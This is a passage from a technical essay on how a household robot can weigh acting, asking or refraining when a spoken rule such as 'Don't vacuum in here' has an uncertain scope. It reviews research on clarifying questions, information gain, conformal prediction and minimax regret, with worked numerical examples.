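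Conformal prediction chooses a threshold from data instead, so that the robot meets a target success rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced it to robots that plan with language models, in a system called KnowNo. It works as follows:

1. The language model proposes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a score between 0 and 1.
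2. Beforehand, the researchers collect a few hundred example scenes, label the correct option in each, and record the score the model gave it.
3. For a success target of 85%, they find a cut-off that about 85% of those correct options reach, with a small adjustment for the number of examples.
4. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. If one remains, it acts. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

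The model's scores need not be accurate probabilities. If they are poor, the cut-off drops, more options pass it, and the robot asks more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5 in a kitchen task, the system still met its 85% target for correct plans, but it asked for help in 86% of trials, up from 67%.

They also ran 50 trials in which a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of the trials, compared with 38% when it never asked. It needed help in 58% of steps and 92% of trials. A simpler method tuned to plan equally well needed help in 72% of steps and in every trial. These models are old, and a current one would need less help. The method and its guarantee don't depend on the model.

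The guarantee is that the robot will succeed in at least the target share of new scenes. It applies when the new scenes come from the same distribution as the examples, the robot has an accurate description of the scene and can carry out its plan, and the person always helps correctly. The success rate is an average over scenes, so a robot could meet an 85% target by getting all the easy scenes right and most of the nap-time ones wrong.

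More importantly for norms, the guarantee counts all failures equally. Suppose the model gives "vacuum the living room" a score of 0.8 and "leave it" 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.25, only vacuuming passes, so the robot starts without asking. The guarantee may well hold across many scenes, but the robot can't take into account that waking the baby is five times as bad as cleaning the room is good.

### Deriving the thresholds from costs

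*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a system that sorts an instruction to a robot into one of four conditions (clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe). It then chooses whether to execute the instruction, ask about it or refuse it, based on penalties the operator sets for each choice under each condition. In the main version, the penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, 1 for asking about a clear one and 2 for asking about an unsafe one. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a higher penalty than asking about a clear one because a person who insists might talk the robot into it.

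CATWAY then picks the choice with the lowest expected cost. When an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, it asks if the probability of "unsafe" is between about 0.05 and 0.6, which is close to the vacuum cleaner's band. If we treat the living room job as an instruction with a 0.2 chance of being unsafe, the expected cost is 4.0 for executing, 3.2 for refusing and 1.2 for asking. Operators can adjust the thresholds by changing the costs, without retraining anything.

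A language model classifies the instruction ten times and rates how ambiguous, infeasible and risky it is. A statistical model fitted on 432 labelled household instructions then combines these answers into the probabilities. Derner tested this method with three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. The tests used 441 other household instructions, 181 instructions for a factory robot and a delivery robot, and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home benchmark by other researchers. The figures are average penalties per instruction, so lower is better.

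| Method | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV | Model calls per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 | 11 |
| Conformal prediction | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 10 |
| Fixed thresholds | 0.601 | 0.171 | 0.193 | 1 |
| Prompt that states the costs | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 | 1 |
| Prompt that does not | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 | 1 |

CATWAY was clearly better than either prompt on household instructions. CATWAY, conformal prediction and the fixed thresholds each executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions. CATWAY was also more cautious than the plain prompt, executing 72% of the clear household instructions compared with 92%.

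CATWAY's advantage over conformal prediction was largest on the kind of instructions it was fitted on, but even there the advantage was statistically significant for only two of the six model setups. On other instructions, the two methods performed about equally. Derner correctly notes that a conformal guarantee no longer holds when the domain changes, but conformal prediction still performed well after the change. Telling the model the costs in the prompt was also competitive outside the household set for four of the six setups. Larger models might do even better with such a prompt, but Derner didn't test any.

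The test also showed that bands are useful only if the probabilities vary, and language models often give the same answer ten times out of ten. When Derner relied on the ten votes alone, two of the six setups never executed a clear instruction, because even a unanimous "clear" counted as too uncertain under the calibration. Adding the ratings fixed this. No robot acted on any of these decisions, which were all about written instructions with scripted replies.

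### Rationing questions and learning their value

A household might prefer to limit how many questions the robot can ask each day. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that helped ten simulated people in five homes. Each day had twelve one-hour steps, and each run lasted either five days with one person or nine segments rotating among three people. At each step, the robot could ask what the person was trying to do and then what help they needed, before it had to act. Once it had used up the day's questions, it had to rely on its own guesses.

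He and colleagues trained one version of the robot by trial and error. When it acted without asking, it earned 1 for acting correctly and lost 1 for acting wrongly. When it asked, it lost the penalty for asking, but also earned 1 if it had needed to ask. Another version asked when its estimated probability of needing to ask exceeded the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for an error. The same ratio sets the bottom of our band, 0.3 ÷ 5 = 0.06. Their rule has no upper limit, because the robot always acts in the end rather than holding off.

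The versions that could ask questions generally helped more accurately than those that couldn't, especially in the more open-ended tasks. The two trained versions tended to ask a lot early on and less later, when they could rely on what they had learned. A version prompted with a few examples was also accurate, but it asked the most questions.

To compare the versions, He and colleagues divided accuracy by 1 plus the number of questions per step. This measure penalizes questions quite heavily. A robot that is right 70% of the time without asking scores 0.7, while one that asks at every other step and never makes a mistake scores 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67. The measure also treats all mistakes alike, so it would suit tasks where a mistake means fetching the wrong cup better than tasks where it means waking a baby.

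If the number of questions is limited, the vacuum cleaner should save them for the jobs where they add the most. For the living room during the nap, asking beats the next best choice by 0.5. For the parents' bedroom with nobody asleep (p = 0.1), it beats acting by only 0.2. If the robot has one question left, it should ask about the living room and vacuum the parents' bedroom without asking.

These calculations assume that the robot will make good use of the answer. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure whether it does. During training, they pause a software agent in the middle of a task and run the rest of the task several times. In some runs the agent first asks a particular question, and in others it carries on as normal. The difference in average results is the value of that question to that agent. A second model learns to predict this value, and the finished system asks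 only when the prediction is above zero.

The paper gives the example of two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. Asking about an arrival deadline would help choose between them, but asking which airline the user prefers would reveal a preference that doesn't affect the choice.

Huang and colleagues tested a small language model, Qwen3-4B, in ten settings with simulated users, and CLEAT had the best average score in all of them. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method and 49.2% for a method that estimated the value of a question and used a tuned threshold. Guiding training by how much an answer would reveal about the user's goal worked less well than guiding it by the measured benefit in all six settings where they tried it. Scores dropped by 1.3 to 6.7 points when they stopped updating the predictions during training, because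 the value of a question changes as the agent gets better at using answers and at managing without them.

A home robot couldn't learn this way from its owners, because nobody can replay the same nap to compare what happens when the robot asks a question and when it doesn't. It would have to train in simulation and rely on the simulated parents being similar to the real ones.

### Ask first, act and await correction, or refrain until told

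A robot could also follow a general policy instead of calculating each time. There are good reasons for each of three policies: asking whenever it is in doubt, acting and letting people correct it, and refraining from anything doubtful until someone gives permission.

The best argument for acting first is that users can sometimes correct a mistake easily. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out that most earlier work ignored this possibility by assuming that the interaction ends once the assistant acts. Their system, REVOIR, simulates what the user would say after a question and after an action, then picks whichever leads to the better result after subtracting the burden of each. When users could easily correct an answer to an ambiguous question, REVOIR often calculated that asking first had no benefit.

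Suppose the parent would hear the vacuum start in the living room and stop it before the baby woke. The penalty for a violation might then be only 0.5, and acting would be worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, more than the 0.5 for asking. Acting is better than asking as long as the penalty for a corrected violation is below 1.5. If the baby usually wakes within seconds, the parent would stop the vacuum too late.

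The decision also depends on how often the situation recurs. The table shows each policy's total value over one nap and over ten, at the original costs. These totals hold if the norm stays the same and the robot remembers what it learns.

| Policy | One nap | Ten naps |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 0.5 | 7.7 |
| Act, and the parent objects to the first violation | −0.2 | 7.0 |
| Act, and nobody ever objects | −0.2 | −2.0 |
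| Refrain, and nobody ever gives permission | 0 | 0 |

If the parent objects to the first violation, acting first is nearly as good as asking over ten naps. If the parent is out or too polite to complain, acting first becomes the worst policy. Holding off is safe, but no cleaning gets done.

Refraining makes most sense when a mistake would be irreversible, nobody is available to ask, and the job can wait. It also suits jobs that the norm very probably forbids, since above p = 0.7 the question isn't worth the interruption. However, a robot that refrains rarely finds out that it could have acted. It may also annoy its owners. Derner cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused.

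Asking first is best when violations have serious consequences, corrections come late or not at all, and somebody can answer easily, as is often the case around a sleeping baby. But a robot doesn't need to ask every time. In a simulated household planning test, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also beat an assistant that always asked, by about 6 percentage points. More reasoning doesn't reliably help current models find this balance. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions as they spent more effort on reasoning.

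### When the robot is confidently wrong

All of these methods have the robot ask only when its own estimate is uncertain. Suppose the parent has allowed vacuuming in the living room during naps for months, so the robot now gives only a 0.01 chance that it is forbidden. Then the baby becomes a lighter sleeper, and the parent no longer wants vacuuming during naps. The robot calculates correctly from its outdated probability and, since 0.01 is below the band, vacuums without asking.

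*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with an agent that learns that Kate's favourite drink is Coke. When she is sleepy, it brings her Coke without asking, and she says she prefers tea at such times. The agent had over-generalised a preference that depended on the situation. It had no reason to ask, because its memory already contained an answer.

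They compared four versions of an agent, using GPT-4o. One had no lasting memory, one remembered answers to questions it asked before acting, one remembered corrections it received afterwards, and one remembered both. In the household tests, the agents fetched and put away objects for 40 simulated users with unusual preferences. In the shopping tests, they chose products for 20 simulated users, or declined to buy anything.

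The agents first learned each user's preferences and then took a test in new situations with no feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again, and tested them again. The table shows the percentage of test tasks the agents got right.

| What the agent learned from | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
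|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections after acting | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tests, the agent that relied on questions performed worse after the change than the agent with no memory. It rarely asked anything during the second round of learning because it was already confident in its answers. It did much better in the shopping tests, but the agents that received corrections outperformed it in both.

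Asking questions added little to the test scores of an agent that already received corrections. In the household tests after the change, the difference was only half a point, well within the margin of error. Questions mainly prevented mistakes early in the learning period, which the test scores don't include. That benefit is considerable if each early mistake does harm, such as waking a baby.

Liang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using both corrections and questions. If preferences change K times and the agent corrects itself after the first mistake each time, the changes cause at most about K mistakes. An agent that never receives corrections can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Questions help when the agent knows that it is unsure. If each question has m equally likely answers, each one divides the remaining chance of error by about m, so three yes-or-no questions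 would reduce it to about an eighth of its original value.

The argument relies on someone correcting the agent when it is wrong. In the shopping tests, the simulated user corrected the agent even when it wrongly declined to buy something, but real parents would seldom notice that the robot had held off needlessly. Zhang and colleagues' robot follows remembered feedback whenever an action has already received it in a nearly identical situation, so it could also make mistakes if a rule changes.

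One remedy is to make the robot less certain of old beliefs over time. Suppose it assumes a 2% chance each week that the rule about the living room has flipped, and receives no new evidence. If it starts with a 0.01 probability that vacuuming there during naps is forbidden, after three weeks the probability is back in the band where the robot asks. If it starts at 0.98, the probability takes 22 weeks to fall below 0.7. The robot would recheck its permissions much sooner than its prohibitions, although nobody is likely to correct a mistaken prohibition.

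The robot would do better to look beyond the next job. At p = 0.98, asking is worth 0.02 − 0.3 = −0.28 if the answer affects only one nap, so the robot should not ask. But if a yes would let it vacuum during the next hundred naps, asking is worth 0.02 × 100 − 0.3 = 1.7, so it should ask.

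## Choosing the question that separates the possible scopes

Once the robot has decided to ask, it has to pick a question. After "Don't vacuum in here", its probabilities are 0.4 for H1 (never in this room), 0.1 for H2 (never in any bedroom), 0.3 for H3 (never where someone is asleep) and 0.2 for H4 (nowhere while anyone is asleep). It could ask, for example:

- Q1: "May I vacuum here when nobody is asleep?"
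- Q2: "May I vacuum the living room while the baby sleeps?"
- Q3: "May I vacuum the other bedroom when nobody is asleep?"

The best question depends on whether the goal is to learn as much as possible about the norm's scope or to make the best decision about the robot's next job.

### Measuring information in bits

*Entropy* measures how uncertain the robot is about the scope:

entropy = −Σ P(h) × log₂ P(h)

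The sum runs over the candidate scopes h, and the result is in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Entropy is 2 bits when four scopes are equally likely and 0 when the robot is certain of one. The robot's current probabilities give 1.85 bits, so it has learned very little from hearing "in here" instead of a bare "no".

The *expected information gain* of a question is the average drop in entropy that its answer will bring:

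gain = entropy now − Σ P(answer) × entropy after that answer

If the parent answers "no" to Q1, H1 and H2 remain, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.72 bits. If the parent answers "yes", H3 and H4 remain, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and an entropy of 0.97 bits. The two answers are equally likely, so the average entropy afterwards is 0.85 bits and the gain is 1 bit.

When every scope implies a definite answer, as these do, a question's expected information gain equals the entropy of its answer, so the robot needs only the probability of a "yes" to calculate it.

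| Question | "No" under | Chance of "yes" | Chance of "no" | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1: here, nobody asleep | H1, H2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Q2: living room, baby asleep | H4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Q3: other bedroom, nobody asleep | H2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| "May I vacuum the nursery now?" | all four | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No yes-or-no question can gain more than 1 bit, so by this measure nothing beats Q1.

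### The most informative question may not be the most useful

In the same living room job, the baby is asleep in the nursery and the values are unchanged: 1 for an allowed clean, −5 for a violation, 0 for holding off and −0.3 for a question. Q2 is directly about this job, so it is still worth 0.5.

Q1 is worth less here, even though it is more informative. A "no" would mean that the norm depends on the room, so the robot could clean the living room. But a "yes" would leave H4 with a probability of 0.4, and the robot would have to hold off. Q1 is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.3 = 0.2. Q3 is worth −0.2, because only a "no", with a probability of 0.1, would let the robot clean. The robot would do better to hold off without asking than to ask Q3.

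*Value of Information* (2026) turns this comparison into a rule for AI agents in general. The agent calculates each question's value minus its cost and asks the question with the highest result. If no result is above zero, it stops asking and takes the best action it has.

The ranking of the questions depends on which jobs the robot has ahead. The next table shows how much each question would improve the robot's decision about each of four jobs, before subtracting the penalty for asking.

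| Next job | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living room, baby asleep in the nursery | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Nursery, nobody asleep | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Other bedroom, nobody asleep | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Living room, grandparent asleep on the sofa | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

If the robot expects to face each job once, Q1 is worth 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3, compared with 0.7 for Q2 and 0.4 for Q3. If only the first two jobs matter, Q1 is the best choice if the robot expects to clean the empty nursery more often than the living room during naps. These figures assume that the robot asks one question and gets no other feedback. So a robot that has just moved in should probably start with Q1, while one waiting at the living room door should ask Q2.

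Information gain is a reasonable guide when the robot can't predict which jobs are coming. It equals the value of information for a robot whose only task is to state a probability for each scope, and whose score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. A vacuum cleaner has a different task, and it can clean the living room well without learning whether the parent meant H1 or H2.

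Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing REVOIR, their assistant that weighs asking against acting, with two other versions of it. One chose questions by information gain, and the other kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a threshold. All three had to answer ambiguous factual questions from a user played by a language model. With GPT-5.4-mini, the two alternatives were about as accurate as the original but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. With a much smaller model, the original had the best overall score once the penalty for each question exceeded 0.008 points on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. With no penalty, it came second. Choosing by decision value thus mainly reduces the number of questions, which matters a good deal when a parent has to answer them.

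A perfect decision-maker can't lose on average from a free answer, because it can ignore the answer. But Huang and colleagues point out that a real agent may misuse an answer and do worse than if it had never asked.

### Wrong answers and follow-up questions

A parent who is half listening may answer wrongly. Suppose this happens 10% of the time, whichever question the robot asks. The gain from Q1 falls from 1 bit to 0.53, and the gain from Q2 falls from 0.72 to 0.36. For the living room decision, Q2 is now worth 0.32 instead of 0.5, because the robot will sometimes vacuum when it shouldn't and sometimes hold off needlessly. If the parent answers wrongly more than about 28% of the time, Q2 isn't worth asking for this decision.

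Error rates can also differ between questions. A tired parent could easily hear Q1 as "May I vacuum here?" and say no. If that raises the error rate for Q1 to 20% while Q2 stays at 5%, Q1 yields 0.28 bits and Q2 yields 0.49, so how easy the questions are to answer can reverse their ranking.

The robot should therefore lower the probability of an unlikely scope instead of ruling it out. With a 10% error rate, a "yes" to Q2 reduces the probability of H4 from 0.2 to about 0.03. A later objection in the kitchen can raise that probability again, which would be impossible if the robot had set it to zero.

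Most systems choose the question that looks best now, without considering what they might ask next. This usually works well but is not always optimal. If the robot starts with Q1 and the answers are reliable, it needs exactly two questions to identify the scope: Q2 after a "yes", or Q3 after a "no". Starting with "Do you mean just this room?" gains slightly less information, 0.97 bits, but a "yes" identifies the scope immediately. After a "no", the robot can ask whether the parent means only rooms where someone is asleep and then, if necessary, ask a third question to separate H2 from H4. On average, this plan takes 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 questions.

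A more serious problem with looking only one question ahead is that a robot can stop asking too early. Suppose that vacuuming the hall during a nap is fine only if the baby sleeps deeply and the nursery door keeps out the noise. Each condition holds with a probability of 0.8, independently of the other. After one favourable answer, the chance that vacuuming is fine is 0.8, and acting would be worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. The robot would not vacuum, so asking either question alone would lose 0.3 points. But asking the first question and, if the answer is favourable, the second is worth 0.64 − 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.1. REVOIR has this limitation, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest finding efficient ways to estimate value several steps ahead.

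### Letting a language model write the questions

A robot in a real home has to come up with its own candidate questions. Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, built a robot that does this while putting groceries into a fridge the way a particular person likes. The robot starts with two demonstrations, which often fit several preferences, much as one correction fits several scopes. It then works as follows:

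1. A language model proposes five preferences that fit both demonstrations. Each starts with a probability of 0.2.
2. The robot plans where to put the new groceries under each preference. It scores every plan against every preference by the share of items that would end up in an acceptable place.
3. A language model writes two yes-or-no questions for each pair of preferences, to help tell them apart. Five preferences make ten pairs, so the robot has 20 questions.
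4. A language model plays a person with each preference in turn and answers all the questions. From this, the robot estimates how likely a "yes" is under each preference.
5. The robot asks the question with the highest expected information gain, updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule and removes the question from its list.
6. It repeats step 5 until one plan is good enough. For each preference, it compares the plan with the best plan available, and the average shortfall, weighted by the probabilities, must be no more than 0.07.

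Steps 1 to 4 took almost ten minutes with the models of the time. After that, the robot could choose each question in a few milliseconds, so the person didn't have to wait between questions.

APRICOT chooses questions by information gain but decides when to stop by decision value. Two possible preferences may differ on where cheese goes, but if there is no cheese in the shopping bag, the same plan can satisfy both, so the robot doesn't need to find out which is right. Step 5 could still pick a question about cheese, though this is less likely because the language model that writes the questions is given the groceries and the plans. In the nursery example, the robot could stop without separating H1 from H2 if it never cleans the other bedroom.

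In 100 test cases with a simulated user, APRICOT found a preference equivalent to the right one 58% of the time, after an average of 2.15 questions. The success rate was 43% for a language model that had the same five candidate preferences but chose the questions and interpreted the answers itself. It was 39% for a language model that handled the whole conversation without a list of candidates, and 35% for a system that asked no questions. APRICOT also asked 46% fewer questions than the model with the candidates and 72% fewer than the model without them. With a real fridge, APRICOT found the right preference in somewhat more than half of nine scenarios.

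Wang and colleagues traced each of the 42 failures in the simulated tests to a cause. Wrong answers to questions accounted for 35.7%. In most of those cases, the simulated user's answer contradicted its preference, and in the rest, the robot misjudged how a person with a given preference would answer. In another 26.2%, the right preference was never among the five candidates, so no question could have led to it. In 19%, the robot and the user disagreed about categories, such as whether a tomato is a vegetable.

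When Wang and colleagues lowered the stopping threshold so that APRICOT asked more questions, its accuracy fell on the two most complex kinds of preference, those with exceptions and those with conditions. Most norms with a scope are of these kinds. Accuracy probably fell because each extra question brought another chance of a wrong answer, which the robot then treated as correct. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to answer the questions. A current model would make far fewer such mistakes, but people will still make some.

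### Uncertain objects and poorly taught features

A robot can simply ask about whatever it is least sure of, without predicting what each answer would reveal. In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) do this with the ownership of household objects, which a robot needs to know to follow a request such as "bring me my cup". Their system, COIN, gives a language model short descriptions of the people in the home and a record of who has used each object. The model scores each person between 0 and 1 as a possible owner.

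COIN then applies conformal prediction to these scores, as KnowNo did to possible actions, to produce a list of possible owners that aims to include the true owner at least 80% of the time. An object's uncertainty is 1 minus the average score of the people on that list. COIN asks about uncertain objects, usually naming the one or two likeliest owners and offering "someone else" as another option. It uses the answers when it scores nearby or similar-looking objects.

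In a simulated home with three people and 34 objects, COIN identified exactly the right owner or owners for 98.8% of the objects, compared with 57.4% when it asked no questions. An earlier system that chose questions by information gain scored 67.4%.

This does not quite show that COIN's way of choosing questions is better than information gain, because the earlier system also lacked descriptions of the people and a record of use. COIN also asked more questions, 28.4 on average compared with the earlier system's 19.7. With 34 objects, that is close to asking about everything, so much of its accuracy must come from having been told the answer. The descriptions and the usage record did save some questions, since COIN needed 33.3 without the descriptions and 32.5 without the usage record, with almost no change in accuracy.

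Asking about each uncertain case separately can also waste questions. The vacuum cleaner is equally unsure about the empty nursery and the living room where the grandparent is asleep. But H1 and H2 forbid cleaning the nursery and allow cleaning the living room, while H3 and H4 do the reverse, so the answer to Q1 settles whether it may clean each room.

Asking about what seems uncertain also fails when the robot is sure of something that nobody has taught it. Suppose it had given H4 a probability of only 0.001. The expected gain from Q2 would be about 0.01 bits, and the robot would never ask it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study this problem in *Asking Smarter Questions*, which looks at robot arms that learn from demonstrations. A person showing an arm how to carry coffee might avoid the laptop but forget to keep the arm away from people nearby. The robot then draws false conclusions about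 how close to people it may go, and has to use its first questions to correct them.

The method sorts the task's features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant, using the demonstrations and a language model's judgment of relevance. It keeps the robot's beliefs about the well-taught features, erases those about the poorly taught ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones don't matter. The robot then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which is better, choosing each pair by information gain. Since most of the remaining uncertainty is about the poorly taught features, the pairs tend to differ in those. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about.

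Merker and colleagues tested this in simulation with one or two poorly taught features. Across 20 combinations of task and features, correcting the robot's beliefs improved results over the standard method by an average of 13% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in one combination. Correcting the beliefs also worked better than asking about the same features while leaving the mistaken beliefs in place, so the robot's initial beliefs mattered at least as much as how it chose its questions.

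In a study with 12 people, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. However, the researchers told the robot which feature was poorly taught, so the study did not test whether it could identify that feature itself. In the simulations, when the method wrongly put a well-taught feature in the poorly taught group, the robot discarded good information and started at a disadvantage. If the robot's explanations kept directing attention to one poorly taught feature, its results peaked early and then declined, because it learned nothing about how to balance that feature against the others.

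"Don't vacuum in here" specifies a place but not a time, so a robot vacuum should remain uncertain about whether the rule depends on the time of day or on someone being asleep, even if every correction so far has come during a nap.

### Choosing without probabilities

The robot's probability of 0.2 for H4 depends on guesses about how parents talk. The robot can instead choose by *minimax regret*, which needs only the list of scopes. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) applies it to planning problems in which the planner doesn't know exactly how good or bad each action is.

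The regret of a choice under a particular scope is the value of the best choice under that scope minus the value of the choice actually made. The robot finds each choice's largest regret across all the scopes, then takes the choice for which this is smallest. For the living room during the nap, the regrets are:

| Choice | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
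| Hold off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the robot doesn't ask, it should hold off, since the most it can lose is one missed clean. It can also use regret to choose a question, by comparing the largest regret that remains after the least helpful answer to each. With Q2, the regret is 0 after either answer. With Q1 or Q3, a "yes" leaves both H4 and a scope that allows the job possible, so the largest regret stays at 1. The robot should therefore ask Q2, the same question it chose when it calculated with probabilities.

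Minimax regret is less cautious than maximin, a rule that picks the choice with the best worst-case result. Suppose the robot loses only 0.5 points for a violation. It still holds off under maximin, because 0 is better than −0.5. But its largest regret is now 0.5 if it vacuums and 1 if it holds off, so it vacuums under minimax regret.

The drawback is that the robot treats every scope on the list as a serious possibility. Even if H4 had a probability of 0.001, the table would be the same and the robot would still hold off or ask, so a list with many far-fetched scopes causes needless caution. *Act or Clarify?* uses the average regret instead of the largest. In this example, the average regret of holding off is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, which equals the value of learning the right answer for certain. Averaging requires probabilities, which minimax regret does not, so the choice between the two depends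 on how far the designer trusts those probabilities. Minimax regret seems better when the list is short, its scopes are plausible, and the possible harm is serious.

Regan and Boutilier also show how much a planner can leave unlearned. In their simulations, the planner asked yes-or-no questions about whether the reward for an action in a given situation was at least a certain amount. Each answer halved the range of possible values. One strategy always asked about the widest range, while another gave more weight to situations that would be reached by the current best plan or by the plan that would cause it the most regret.

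On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the second strategy reduced the largest regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average. This proved that the planner's plan was the best one, even though the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width. The first strategy shrank the ranges to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

Finding a near-optimal plan took fewer than 50 questions, and the rest were used to prove that it was good. Even 50 is too many to ask a parent. Choosing among four scopes takes far fewer, and the robot should likewise ask only about differences that could change what it does. The basic method also assumes that the answers are correct, and Regan and Boutilier leave mistaken answers to future work.

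### Finding exceptions that are not on the list

Suppose a glass breaks on the nursery floor while the baby is asleep. The question "May I vacuum up the glass now?" has zero expected information gain and no value under minimax regret, because all four scopes forbid vacuuming there during a nap. Yet the parent might well say yes. To find exceptions like this, the robot has to consider which facts could change the verdict, including facts that are not in any of its scopes.

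In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to generate questions about facts that could change a moral judgment. The judgments come from Delphi, a model that rates short descriptions of actions as bad, OK or good. Delphi might rate offering someone a cup of coffee as good. "Who did you offer it to?" is a useful follow-up, because the rating could change if the answer is a toddler rather than a colleague. "When did you offer it?" is less useful, because few answers would change the rating.

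The question-writing model first learned from questions that crowdworkers had written about 6,425 situations, with five questions for each. It then improved by trial and error:

1. The model writes a question about a situation.
2. A second model imagines two answers, one that strengthens the original verdict and one that weakens it.
3. A third model merges each answer with the situation, for example into "offering a cup of coffee to a toddler".
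4. Delphi gives the probability that each version is bad, OK or good.
5. The question-writing model receives a reward that grows with the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

The measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which also uses entropy:

divergence = entropy of the averaged probabilities − average of the two entropies

Suppose Delphi gives the colleague version a 0.9 chance of being good and a 0.1 chance of being OK, and the toddler version a 0.9 chance of being bad and a 0.1 chance of being OK. The divergence is then 0.90 bits. If the answers were instead "in the morning", with a 0.9 chance of being good and a 0.1 chance of being OK, and "in the evening", with a 0.8 chance of being good and a 0.2 chance of being OK, the divergence would be only 0.01 bits.

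Pyatkin and colleagues tested ClarifyDelphi on 500 situations. For each question, people said whether they could think of one answer that would support their judgment of the situation and another that would weaken it. They could do both for 44% of ClarifyDelphi's questions, compared with 37% for a model that always asked "why". None of the other methods did better than "why", which supports Arnold and Scheutz's view that a norm's purpose is worth asking about.

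The systems ranked differently when judged by Delphi's own verdicts. Another system wrote many questions for each situation and kept the one with the largest divergence. The imagined answers to its questions reversed Delphi's verdict 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ClarifyDelphi, but people could think of both kinds of answer for only 35% of its questions. Its questions apparently changed Delphi's verdict more often than they would change a person's. Any robot that chooses questions using a model of human judgment runs this risk, although current models judge everyday situations much better than Delphi did.

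The reward also ignores how likely each imagined answer is, so a question about a one-in-a-million emergency can score as high as one about something that happens every day. The method is therefore good at suggesting exceptions but poor at deciding which ones are worth asking the parent about.

Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, generate the circumstances directly instead of asking a question. For example, setting a fire becomes more acceptable "at a BBQ" and less acceptable "in a field of dry grass". Their model also generates a reason for each circumstance, such as that the fire would probably burn out of control. They used it to build a collection of 578,000 circumstances, each with a reason, covering 115,000 actions. People judged 85.9% of a sample of the circumstances to be valid. The reasons are useful to a robot because they suggest further cases.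 If vacuuming during a nap is unacceptable because of the noise, a quiet setting might be acceptable.

A robot vacuum cleaner could use a language model in the same way to add scopes to its list. If the model listed clearing up a hazard as a common exception, the robot could split H3 into two versions, one with no exceptions and one that allows vacuuming up broken glass, and do the same for the other scopes. If the robot gave the exception a probability of 0.5, the expected information gain from the question about glass would rise from 0 to 1 bit.

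The robot may still do better to wait before asking. Suppose the chance of a glass breaking during a nap in the next month is 1%, and knowing the answer at that moment would be worth 10 points. Asking now would be worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points on average, less than the 0.3-point penalty for interrupting the parent. The robot should therefore keep the exception on its list and ask if a glass breaks.

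## Wording the question and reading the answer

Suppose the robot has to ask a busy parent whether it may vacuum the nursery when nobody is asleep. The parent may reply "yes", "not usually" or "not today". The wording of the question affects how easily the parent can answer and what the parent concludes about the robot.

### Verdicts, demonstrations and features

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, describe three kinds of question for robots that learn from people:

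- A *label question* asks for a verdict on an action. The robot does something and asks whether it was right.
- A *demonstration question* asks the person to show the robot what to do from a starting point the robot has chosen.
- A *feature question* asks whether some property of the situation matters, or what values it may take.

The vacuum cleaner can ask, "May I vacuum the living room now?" It shouldn't start up beside a sleeping baby to find out whether it's allowed. Demonstrations are little use for teaching a prohibition, because nobody can demonstrate not vacuuming. The remaining type, feature questions, comes in four forms. In the table, f is a property, such as the room, and f₁ is one of its values.

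| Form | Pattern | As a question about scope |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance test | Does f matter? | "Does it matter which room I'm in?" |
| Invariance test | Does f have to be f₁? | "Is it only this room that's off limits?" |
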